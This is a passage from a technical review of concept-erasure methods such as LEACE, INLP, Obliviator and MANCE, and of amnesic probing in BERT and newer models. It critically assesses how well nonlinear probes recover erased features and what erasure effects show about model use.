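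The guarantee holds only where the eraser acts, so it does not cover vectors at other positions or anything that later layers add. Fitting a separate eraser for every layer of the unedited model may not solve this, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer, and the next eraser no longer matches them. *LEACE* instead fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited vectors on, fits the next eraser to the vectors that arrive, and continues through the model in this way. In early trials, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed, since an oblique projection can lengthen a vector. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection stopped the growth and kept the guarantee, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy PC = 0 also satisfies it.

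## What nonlinear probes find after linear removal

LEACE and mean projection give every class the same average vector, which is all that linear guardedness requires. The classes can still differ in other ways, and nonlinear probes often use those differences to recover much of the erased feature. Researchers have therefore built erasers that target nonlinear probes too.

### Equal averages, separate classes

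Suppose a coordinate x is +1 or −1 for class A and +3 or −3 for class B, with all four values equally likely. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the class is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves every value unchanged.

The value of x also ranks the classes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5, because +3 lies above both values of class A and −3 lies below both. A linear classifier can still reach 75 percent accuracy by answering B whenever x exceeds 2, which gets all of class A and half of class B right.

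Two neurons can separate the classes completely:

y = ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For class B, where x is 3 or −3, one of the terms is 1 and the other is 0, so y is 1. For class A, where x is 1 or −1, both terms are 0, so y is 0. An MLP layer that contains these two neurons can add y to the residual stream along a new direction, where a linear probe can classify every example correctly. GELU also works, giving about 0.84 for class B and −0.16 for class A.

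These classes differ in variance, but an eraser that equalized variances as well as means could still leave them distinguishable. For example, suppose class A stays at ±1, while class B is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 otherwise. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no values. Every probe is guaranteed to fail only if the two distributions are identical.

### How much survives LEACE and INLP

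Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased three features from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The features were sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response. They then trained a new MLP probe with 128 hidden neurons on the edited vectors. These are its average accuracies in percent:

| Feature | Guessing the most common class | After LEACE | After LEACE and two further directions |
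|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 |

The averages combine very different results from different models. After LEACE, the probe identified sycophancy 92.0 percent of the time in Mistral-7B, but did no better than guessing in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The probe recovered somewhat less after INLP than after LEACE, scoring between 14 and 16 points above guessing across all features, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

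The last column shows the effect of also projecting out the two directions along which the classes' variances differ most. This removed nearly all of the remaining sycophancy signal, so most of that signal came from differences in variance, as in the ±1 and ±3 example. Most of the gender signal survived, so the surviving part must depend on other differences between the classes.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found even more leakage in an older experiment on GloVe word vectors. After they removed gender with a linear eraser like RLACE, a linear classifier identified gender correctly 54 percent of the time, while an MLP with one hidden layer did so 97 percent of the time.

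### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

The same paper describes an attempt to extend linear erasure to nonlinear probes using kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of longer feature lists, one computed from each vector. For a single coordinate x, a quadratic kernel corresponds to a list containing x and x². In the example above, x² is 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so a linear probe on the longer list can distinguish the classes.

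The eraser works in three steps:

1. Compute an approximate list of 1,024 kernel features for each vector.
2. Play the RLACE game on these lists, to find one direction whose removal defeats every linear predictor.
3. Train an MLP that turns each original vector into a new vector of the same size, whose kernel features match the edited list as closely as possible.

The match in the last step is usually imperfect. For example, deleting x² from the list for x = 3 changes (3, 9) to (3, 0), which is not the list for any number.

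On the GloVe vectors, a classifier that used the same kernel as the eraser identified gender correctly 49 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the kernel. But the erasure didn't protect against other classifiers. The MLP was right 97 percent of the time whichever kernel the eraser used, and erasing with a mixture of kernels worked no better. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel averaged 59 percent accuracy, while one with a polynomial kernel with different settings averaged 98 percent.

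Linear removal did little damage to other information. The correlation between the GloVe vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's vectors for biographies, accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 76.93 to 74.19 percent. But an MLP could still predict gender almost perfectly from the GloVe vectors, so the small drop there is little evidence of how much other information thorough erasure would remove.

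Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* why the protection is so narrow. Removing a direction from a kernel's features prevents probes that are linear in those features from recovering the concept, but a probe that is nonlinear in them can still succeed, just as an MLP can succeed on the original vectors after LEACE.

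### IGBP, Obliviator and MANCE

IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection), an eraser from 2023, trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe can't tell the classes apart. It then trains a new probe and repeats. If f(x) is the probe's score, with f = 0 at the boundary, the move is a Newton step:

x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

In the example, a probe with the score |x| − 2 has boundaries at 2 and −2. The step moves 1 and 3 to 2, and −1 and −3 to −2. This erases the class and preserves the sign of x. Real probes have curved boundaries in hundreds of dimensions, so a single step probably lands near the boundary, not exactly on it. This leaves small offsets that the next probe could detect.

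Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, reduces a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between kernel features of the vector and kernel features of the label. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the vector and the label are independent. The estimate from n examples is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

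K holds the kernel similarity of every pair of vectors, L holds the same for the labels, and H subtracts the averages. Unlike the earlier kernel method, Obliviator applies the kernel to the vectors after editing them, which is where a reader would apply it. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a neural network that transforms the vectors so that their HSIC with the unwanted feature falls. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original vectors and, if they are available, with the labels of a task to preserve.
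2. Consider functions of the new vectors that have zero covariance with the unwanted feature. Among these, find the ones that covary most with the information to preserve, and use their values as the vectors for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on vectors from BERT, GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model. They measured leakage by the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes, and ran Obliviator until that accuracy was close to chance. Because they used this stopping rule, Obliviator's near-chance result is less informative than how much leakage other methods left and how much other information survived. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, the best competing method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset.

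When Obliviator used task labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's vectors caused only a mild drop in profession accuracy. The drop was usually larger without task labels, and it also grew when the unwanted feature and the task were more strongly correlated in the data. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of coordinates from the original vectors, in which case researchers can't put it back into the model's residual stream.

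MANCE (manifold aware concept erasure) keeps its edits close to the vectors that natural text or images produce. The idea is that natural vectors occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and an edit that leaves this region is more likely to damage other information. MANCE makes 60 rounds of small edits:

1. Train an MLP probe to predict the feature from the current vectors. To save time, do this only every eight rounds.
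2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbors among the unedited vectors, and compute the main directions along which they vary.
3. Take the gradient of the probe's prediction, keep only the part along those directions, and give more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Remove some of the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbors.

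The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and projects out the two directions of unequal variance. Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of the 13 language models with each of the three features, and the other 80 paired each of 40 facial attributes in image vectors with each of two sets of control features.

For every setting, they measured how much accuracy a probe lost on the control features, such as profession when the target was gender. They then compared methods at equal limits on this loss. The table gives the results for text. Leakage is the test probe's average accuracy above guessing, in percentage points. Each fraction is the number of settings where the test probe was at chance, out of those where the method met the limit.

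| Eraser | Leakage, loss up to 1 point | At chance | Leakage, loss up to 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5/38 | 18.6 | 5/39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7/38 | 13.7 | 8/39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4/37 | 9.4 | 4/38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13/39 | 4.0 | 13/39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13/35 | 1.8 | 24/39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19/33 | 0.0 | 34/38 |

The image results show the same pattern. When the controls were the five attributes most correlated with the target, MANCE++ met a 3-point limit for 34 of the 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15. But MANCE took about eight minutes on a task that LEACE finished in under four seconds, and it needs another search for neighbors to edit a new input.

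MANCE++ clearly leaves less for this test probe to find, but the figures probably overstate how much it removes. The test probe had 128 hidden neurons and 200 training steps, while the probes MANCE trained against had 512 neurons and 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues also used the test accuracy they report to choose the best round for each limit. The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain too, because one table shows it meeting the 1-point limit in all 39 text settings and another shows it doing so in only 13.

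It is also unclear whether MANCE works because it keeps vectors near natural ones. A version without this restriction left 6 to 10 points of leakage, but it also dropped the separate limit on how far each vector could move, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

### The limit that correlated features impose

Some leakage is unavoidable if an eraser must preserve a feature that is correlated with its target. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a dataset are women, nine in ten surgeons are men, and the two professions are equally common. Anyone who can read the profession from an edited vector can guess the gender with 90 percent accuracy. In general, if X′ is the edited vector, S the erased feature and Y another feature that X′ still determines, the data-processing inequality gives

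I(X′; S) ≥ I(Y; S)

Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they measured reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. A model with better separated features may well reduce this trade-off, but no model can reduce it below the limit set by the correlation in the data.

Some of the best results look suspicious. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of 13 models while profession accuracy fell by at most 5 points, even though Avitan and colleagues describe gender and profession as strongly correlated. A classifier could predict the profession and guess the gender from it, unless its errors about profession happened to cancel the correlation. It seems more likely that the small test probe missed gender information that was still there.

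### When the probe does the computing

A strong probe can also overstate what the model represents. Suppose a vector represents the number 7, and a large probe learns to predict whether the number is prime. The probe may have computed this from the number, in which case its success doesn't show that the model represented primality. Likewise, a probe that predicts gender from profession doesn't show that the model's own representation of gender survived erasure. In both cases the information is present, but the probe did some of the computation needed to extract it.

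Control tasks help measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn labels. If a large probe scores 97 percent on part of speech and 92 percent on random labels for the same words, its accuracy on part of speech is little evidence of how the model organizes grammar. A small probe that scores 95 and 60 percent gives much stronger evidence that the model represents part of speech.

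If a probe succeeds on a control task after erasure, that also shows leakage, because vectors that still identify the words carry any feature that the word alone determines. Control tasks don't help with biographies that each appear only once, because a probe can't predict one biography's random label from the labels of others. Testing on fresh data rules out memorization in that case, but it doesn't show that the model represented the feature.

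Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to learn the feature. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. With k classes and n₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

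L = n₁ log₂ k − Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum covers all later examples. Suppose there are 1,600 examples and two equally common classes. If the feature is easy to read, the probe might guess for the first 100 labels and then need 0.3 bits for each of the rest, for a total of 100 + 450 = 550 bits. If the feature is well hidden, the probe might guess for the first 800 labels before reaching the same performance, for a total of 800 + 240 = 1,040 bits.

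Final accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the difference in length shows that the probe needed far more data to learn the hidden feature. Both lengths are well below the 1,600 bits needed without the vectors, so the information is present in both cases. An eraser that raises the length from 550 to 1,040 bits has made the feature harder to read without removing it.

A test for deletion needs the strongest possible probe, so a researcher should keep enlarging the probe until its performance on fresh data stops improving. To test what the next layer could read, the probe should be about as powerful as that layer. The 128-neuron test probe is very small by this standard, since each MLP in Mistral-7B has 14,336 hidden neurons. But a probe with 14,336 neurons and freely trained weights may be too flexible, because the model's own neurons have fixed weights. A linear probe trained on the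 activations of the next layer's neurons would be a closer match.

### Features hidden by encryption

Trying larger and larger probes cannot fully settle whether a feature has been removed. *LEACE* points out that a vector could encode a feature cryptographically. For example, some coordinates could hold a random-looking number, and another could hold the feature as a 0 or 1, with a secret function of that number determining whether the bit is flipped. If the function is cryptographically secure, no probe of practical size will do better than guessing unless it has the secret, as with Xu and colleagues' encrypted message.

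To remove the feature and keep everything else, an eraser also has to locate the feature, which may be as hard as decoding it. *LEACE* therefore conjectures that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear decoding of a feature without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. With that knowledge, the researcher could remove the links between the feature and the vector.

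This is a conjecture, and it concerns only erasers that preserve other information, since replacing every vector with the same constant would remove the target information along with everything else. HSIC has the same problem. A value of exactly zero would prove independence, but Akbari and colleagues note that estimating it from a finite sample requires assuming that any dependence is smooth, and a securely encrypted feature violates that assumption.

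A transformer is unlikely to encrypt its features in this strict sense. If later layers use a feature, their weights must be able to decode it, so a network no larger than those layers can read it. But training a new probe may not find the right weights. For example, an MLP can compute whether an even number of 30 coordinates are negative, but gradient descent from random weights rarely learns to do so.

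### What a failed nonlinear probe shows

A probe can fail even when the information is present, as one result from the MANCE experiments shows. After LEACE, the test probe identified gender in Gemma-3-12B 53.9 percent of the time, exactly the rate for guessing the most common class. After the two further directions were also projected out, a new probe reached 60.6 percent. Projecting out directions cannot add information, so the vectors must still have contained gender information after LEACE that the first probe missed. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

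A null result from a nonlinear probe shows only that a probe of this design, trained in this way on this many examples, found no more than a stated amount of signal. Here, a score equal to guessing would rule out an advantage of more than about two points for that trained probe, but a better probe could still have a larger advantage.

The claim that the information is gone is stronger if probes of several designs and sizes all fail on the edited vectors but succeed on the unedited ones. If the original feature is linear, however, that success doesn't show that the probes could detect a nonlinear remainder. A harder test is to plant a weak nonlinear signal in the edited vectors, such as a small difference in variance between two arbitrary groups of examples, and measure how large it must be before the probes detect it. The null result then rules out signals of that kind and at least that size,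 though the probes could still miss a feature encoded in some other way.

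## Removing a property and measuring the change in output

A probe can show that a vector contains a feature, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by erasing the feature inside a running model and measuring how much the predictions change. The reasoning is that if a model relies on a feature, losing it should make the model worse at its task.

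### The procedure and its two controls

Elazar and colleagues tested the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They chose six properties: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), named-entity types, and whether a word starts or ends a phrase. For each one, the test works as follows:

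1. Train a linear probe on BERT's vectors to check that the property is decodable.
2. Run INLP on the vectors until a new linear classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
3. Run BERT on test sentences, apply the resulting projection to the vectors at one layer, and let the rest of the model finish its computation. If the edit comes after the final layer, only the word-prediction step remains.
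4. Compare the predicted words with those of the intact model.

They measured word-prediction accuracy and the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities before and after the edit, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more.

They considered the test unnecessary when a probe performs at chance, although a model may use a feature that a linear probe misses.

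A drop in accuracy can have causes other than the loss of the property, so the method includes two controls. The first removes as many directions as INLP did, but chooses them at random. If this lowers accuracy as much as INLP does, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

The second control gives the true label back to the model, because INLP may also remove features that merely correlate with the property, as a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues appended a 32-dimensional vector identifying the true label to each edited vector and trained the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the label was enough to make up for what the edit removed.

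This control is easier to pass than it looks because the extra training also raises accuracy. The unedited model scored 94 percent, and giving it the labels and extra training raised that by 3 to 4 points. Full recovery therefore means reaching about 97 or 98 percent. Retraining the output layer on the edited vectors without the labels would help show how much of the recovery comes from training alone.

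### Results at the final layer

In the main experiment, BERT sees the word it has to predict, so the intact model is almost always right. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags | Named entities | Phrase start | Phrase end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 11.44 | 13.22 | 31.76 | 86.09 | 59.25 | 58.51 |
| Probe accuracy before removal | 76.00 | 89.50 | 92.34 | 93.53 | 85.12 | 83.09 |
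| Directions removed | 738 | 585 | 264 | 133 | 36 | 22 |
| Word accuracy, intact model | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.00 | 94.00 | 94.00 |
| After INLP | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 | 83.14 | 94.21 | 94.32 |
| After random removal | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 | 92.56 | 93.75 | 93.86 |
| After INLP, label returned | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 | 96.06 | 96.96 | 96.93 |

Removing coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. It lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions, a third of the space, lowered it by 4.5. The KL divergence was 3.21 after INLP and 0.36 after random removal. Adding the label back fully restored accuracy.

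The clearest negative result is for phrase boundaries. A linear probe decodes them far better than guessing, yet when Elazar and colleagues removed them, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly. The researchers suggested that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

The results for dependency labels only weakly support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space and lowered accuracy to 7.05 percent, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12.31 percent, a difference of only about five points. The KL divergences were almost equal, at 8.53 and 8.11. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78 percent, so INLP must have removed much more than the labels, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledged.

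They also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of the effect (rank correlation 0.085 in magnitude, p = 0.871). But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a substantial relationship. The effects also depend partly on how many directions INLP removed. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion, because a single property that is easy to decode but makes no difference when removed is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

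### Masked words

Predicting a word that is already in the input is mostly copying. BERT's training task is harder because a mask token replaces the word, so the model has to infer it from context. On this task, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98 to 33.28 percent, while random removal lowered it to 54.55. Removing named-entity types lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 48.39 percent, while random removal lowered it to 56.88. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than the random controls did.

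The dependency test failed. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has dimensions, and Elazar and colleagues note that no information was left. Accuracy was 4.67 percent after both INLP and random removal, presumably because BERT then predicts the same word at every position.

The loss of coarse part of speech affected some kinds of words much more than others:

| Masked word | Intact model | After INLP | After random removal |
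|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |

After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger labeled as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. This is good evidence that the edit removed grammatical category in particular, since there is no obvious reason general damage would produce this kind of error.

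They then erased one distinction at a time. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered accuracy over all masked words by 5.9 points, more than erasing any other single distinction. Erasing the distinction between nouns and other words lowered it by 1.2 points, hardly more than random removal, which reduced it by at most 0.9.

### Removal from earlier layers

INLP can also edit the vectors at a middle layer, and the remaining layers then run on the edited vectors. Elazar and colleagues first measured how much of the property later layers recovered, by removing it at one layer and training new linear probes at all the layers above. They left out dependency labels and fine-grained part-of-speech tags because removing either takes out too many directions.

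When coarse part of speech was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes at later layers could still largely recover it for unmasked words, scoring 5.72 to 12.69 points below their usual accuracy. After removal from higher layers, they scored 16.57 to 46.39 points below it. The other three properties were also harder to recover after removal from the higher layers.

For masked words, coarse part of speech showed the opposite pattern. After removal from layer 2, probes at all later layers scored 32.7 to 42.1 percent, compared with 31.76 percent for always guessing the most common tag. Named entities were also harder to recover after removal from the lower layers, and phrase starts after removal from the upper layers. Phrase ends were harder to recover after removal from either the lower or the upper layers, but not the middle ones.

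The second measurement was how removing a property at each layer affected word prediction at the end of the model. Elazar and colleagues subtracted accuracy after INLP from accuracy after random removal. For masked words, removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The largest losses were at layer 4 for named entities and layer 6 for phrase ends. Removing phrase starts had a small effect, which was largest at layers 5 and 7. For unmasked words, the largest losses for part of speech and named entities were both at layer 11, at 40.99 and 31.09 points respectively. Removing any of the properties from unmasked words improved prediction at some layers.

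These peaks don't match the probing results. In unmasked words, a linear probe identifies coarse part of speech more than 80 percent of the time at every layer. In masked words, the probe identifies it accurately only towards the last layers, although removing it does the most damage around layer 3. The peak at layer 11 for unmasked words also conflicts with an influential account, based on probing, that described BERT as a pipeline that handles part of speech in its lower layers.

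Elazar and colleagues took the peaks to show which layers are responsible for processing a property. But for coarse part of speech, removal hurts performance most at upper layers for unmasked words, and at lower layers and layer 12 for masked ones. These are broadly the same layers after which the model recovers the property least, so a small effect at a given layer may mean only that later layers recovered the property. The number of directions removed also varies between layers, so even the relative heights of the peaks are uncertain.

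### How the eraser changes the result

The size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the final-layer test with INLP, mean projection and LEACE, each with its own random control. The figures are word-prediction accuracy in percent:

| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags | Coarse tags, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 | 56.98 |
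| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 | 33.29 |
| Random, to match INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 | 54.29 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 | 48.56 |
| Random, to match mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 | 56.87 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 | 50.44 |
| Random, to match LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 | 56.74 |

For dependency labels and fine tags, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property with INLP, so by the method's rules neither result is evidence that the model uses the property. But this control removed too much. It used more than 760 random directions, which remove all or nearly all of a 768-dimensional space, while INLP's directions overlapped and left a rank of more than 100. A fair control would have matched the drop in rank instead of the number of directions.

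Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove very little. Their random controls lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and removing each of the three properties had a clear effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels, accuracy rose to between 96.6 and 96.8 percent for both erasers and all three properties. After INLP, it rose to 87.1 percent for dependency labels and 92.2 percent for fine tags.

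Erasing coarse tags reduced performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection, and 4 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE should remove the same directions, so the difference between them must come from how they alter the rest of the vector.

After LEACE, BERT still predicted 90 percent of unmasked words correctly. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the predicted word usually reveals the tag. By the data-processing inequality, the edited vectors must therefore still contain most of the information about the tag. Linear guardedness allows this because picking the highest of thousands of word scores is not a linear operation. The 4-point drop measures what BERT loses when the tag is no longer linearly readable, which is less than it would lose without the tag, so the small drop does not show that BERT hardly uses part of speech. For unmasked words, removing the tag completely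 would require removing the word too.

The layer where removal has the largest effect also depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* tests this by editing one layer of BERT at a time, using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags on unmasked words. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11, and the paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated there.

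The layer 6 peak differs from the original study, in which INLP had its largest effect on unmasked words at layer 11. The choice of control may explain this. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the damage caused by removing the same number of random directions. *LEACE* used a random projection of rank 18 as its baseline, although 20 rounds of INLP had reduced the rank by 360. Its INLP curve therefore includes any damage from losing hundreds of dimensions. The studies also used different tag sets and stopping rules for INLP. If the control is the main reason, the layer 6 peak reflects BERT's sensitivity to large edits in the middle of the network, and the two studies agree on layer 11.

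### What an effect or its absence shows

Unless the edit was selective, worse predictions after erasure are not evidence that the model uses the property. The random control rules out the possibility that any edit of this size would do the same damage. It doesn't rule out that INLP also removed a correlated feature, or that later layers malfunction because they receive vectors unlike any in training. The label control addresses correlated features, but only through a retrained output layer.

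Erasure can also change accuracy for reasons that are hard to interpret. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports using LEACE to remove negation from BERT at each layer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removal at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59 to 45.7 percent. But removal at the deeper layers improved accuracy on average, which the paper attributes to the loss of a misleading similarity between sentences. A researcher who tested only layer 6 would have concluded that BERT relies on negation for this task.

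Unchanged predictions are evidence that the model doesn't use a property only if the edit removed that property completely. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a vector stores a binary feature y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model reads only the second coordinate, its output doesn't change, even though that output depends entirely on y.

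The two requirements are independent. An edit that removes too much can still give a convincing null result. If the model performs as well after losing both the property and other information, it probably needed none of it. This strengthens the result for phrase boundaries at BERT's final layer, where only the word-prediction step could still use them. An incomplete edit can still provide evidence that the model uses the property if the edit is selective, though it probably underestimates the effect.

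An edit that fully removes one representation can leave behavior intact if the model has another copy of the information. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore adds a second test, downstream rescue. This test damages the model at an early point so that both the feature and the behavior change, then restores only the feature's original value at a later point. If the behavior returns, the damage must have acted at least partly through the feature. Rescue can also fail when the model uses the feature, because restoring one component doesn't help if the model needs several at once. Che and Li treat success in either test as evidence of use and failure in one as inconclusive.

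### Tests on newer models

Many later tests remove a single probe direction, a much weaker edit than the original method. Barez and colleagues even define amnesic probing as projecting out only one direction. Jiang tested this edit on four-layer transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (an alternative to transformers that updates a running state). Each model had learned to track one property of a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd, the combined result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

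On the first two tasks, removing that one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, which looks like evidence that the models don't use the property. INLP supported the opposite conclusion, because in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture it eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of the model's advantage over chance, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated less than 4 percent. For the bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128 without reducing the probe to chance, and removing that many random directions was itself destructive. Jiang therefore compared the two methods at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83 percent of its advantage after INLP and 4 percent after random removal.

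In one Mamba run, a new probe scored 51.4 percent on the odd-or-even task after INLP, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. The edit was at the last of the four layers, so only the output stage could have extracted the answer from the edited vectors. The probe probably missed information that the model's weights could still use.

Jiang then fine-tuned two small pretrained models on the odd-or-even task. INLP removed 71 percent of the advantage over chance in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 89 percent in Mamba-130M. Erasing random subspaces of 256 directions removed 2.4 and 1.3 percent, respectively. Across the pretrained runs, the erasure reached chance within that limit in only 4 of 16 cases, so Jiang treats these effects as lower bounds.

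*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses LEACE to remove syntactic information from transformers trained for translation and semantic parsing, and checks both requirements. Word-for-word translation got only slightly worse, so the edit was fairly selective. The measure of completeness was the share of sentences in which a linear probe still labeled every word correctly, which was zero in almost all conditions and at most 9.7 percent. This criterion is lenient, because a probe that labels 60 percent of words correctly would get every word right in fewer than 1 in 100 ten-word sentences.

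*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applies LEACE to two language models that take speech as input, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, to test whether they depend on an internal transcript. Erasing text information reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task. Random erasure of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 4.0 points on classifying news topics and 1.5 points on judging sentiment. The paper concludes that the models need the text information, and the contrast with random erasure is strong. But guessing between positive and negative sentiment would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means the models stopped giving usable answers. The edit probably disrupted more than their access to the spoken words.

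The result also depended on the probe's definition of text. For Qwen2-Audio, erasing the sequence of letters reduced accuracy to zero on four of five tasks, while erasing only the frequency of each letter left accuracy at 20.1 percent on news topics and 35.5 percent on sentiment. For Ultravox, erasing letter frequencies lowered accuracy more than erasing the sequence.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports removing a negation direction from the last token of the prompt in larger text models, one layer at a time. The effect on the answer was largest at layer 18 in Gemma 3 4B, layer 25 in Gemma 3 12B, layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 18 in Qwen3.5-9B. As in BERT, this peak may mark the layer where the model depends most on negation, or the point after which the model can no longer recover negation from the earlier tokens.

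Null results from removing one direction are harder to interpret. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe distinguished true from false statements in Minerva-7B with up to 77 percent accuracy. Ablating the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model gave a false one, while ablating the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11. The paper infers that the probe's direction plays no part in sustaining the false answer. However, the probe was only about 61 percent accurate in the band of layers where its direction was ablated, so the ablation may have removed very little information about truth.

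*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar test on memorized text in Pythia-70M. Projecting out a probe's direction at one layer reduced the signal that marks memorized passages from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited them. The log-probability of the memorized text fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, so each token became at most about 11 percent less likely. The model can evidently recite without that direction. However, a quarter of the signal remained immediately after the edit and part of the rest returned two layers later, so the test can't show whether the model could recite without the information.

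## Why removed information comes back in later layers

After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from BERT's lower layers, probes at higher layers could still largely recover it. No layer can create information about the input, so either the feature survived at unedited positions, or the edited vectors still held it in a form that linear probes could not read. Later layers can make such a feature linearly decodable again if attention copies it from another position, an MLP turns a nonlinear trace into a linear one, or later components recompute it from correlated features.

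### Making sure the feature was gone

Sometimes a feature only seems to come back in later layers because the edit never removed it. Jiang found that a feature can survive even when the edit deletes every direction the original probe used. Before claiming that later layers recovered a feature, researchers therefore need to show that a freshly trained probe cannot detect it at the edited layer.

Two reports of recovery don't clearly meet this condition. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* attributes the partial return of the memorization signal in Pythia-70M to later layers deriving it again, but those layers may only have amplified the quarter of the signal that survived the edit.

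*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) trained linear probes on a vision transformer to predict the depth of each image patch, meaning its distance from the camera. Projecting out a probe's direction raised that probe's error by 49 to 165 percent, and Sanghavi took this as evidence that depth is concentrated in a single direction. However, a linear probe computes w · x + b, so once the direction w is removed, it outputs the constant b for every patch. Its error had to rise regardless of what other information the vectors contained.

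### Three routes back

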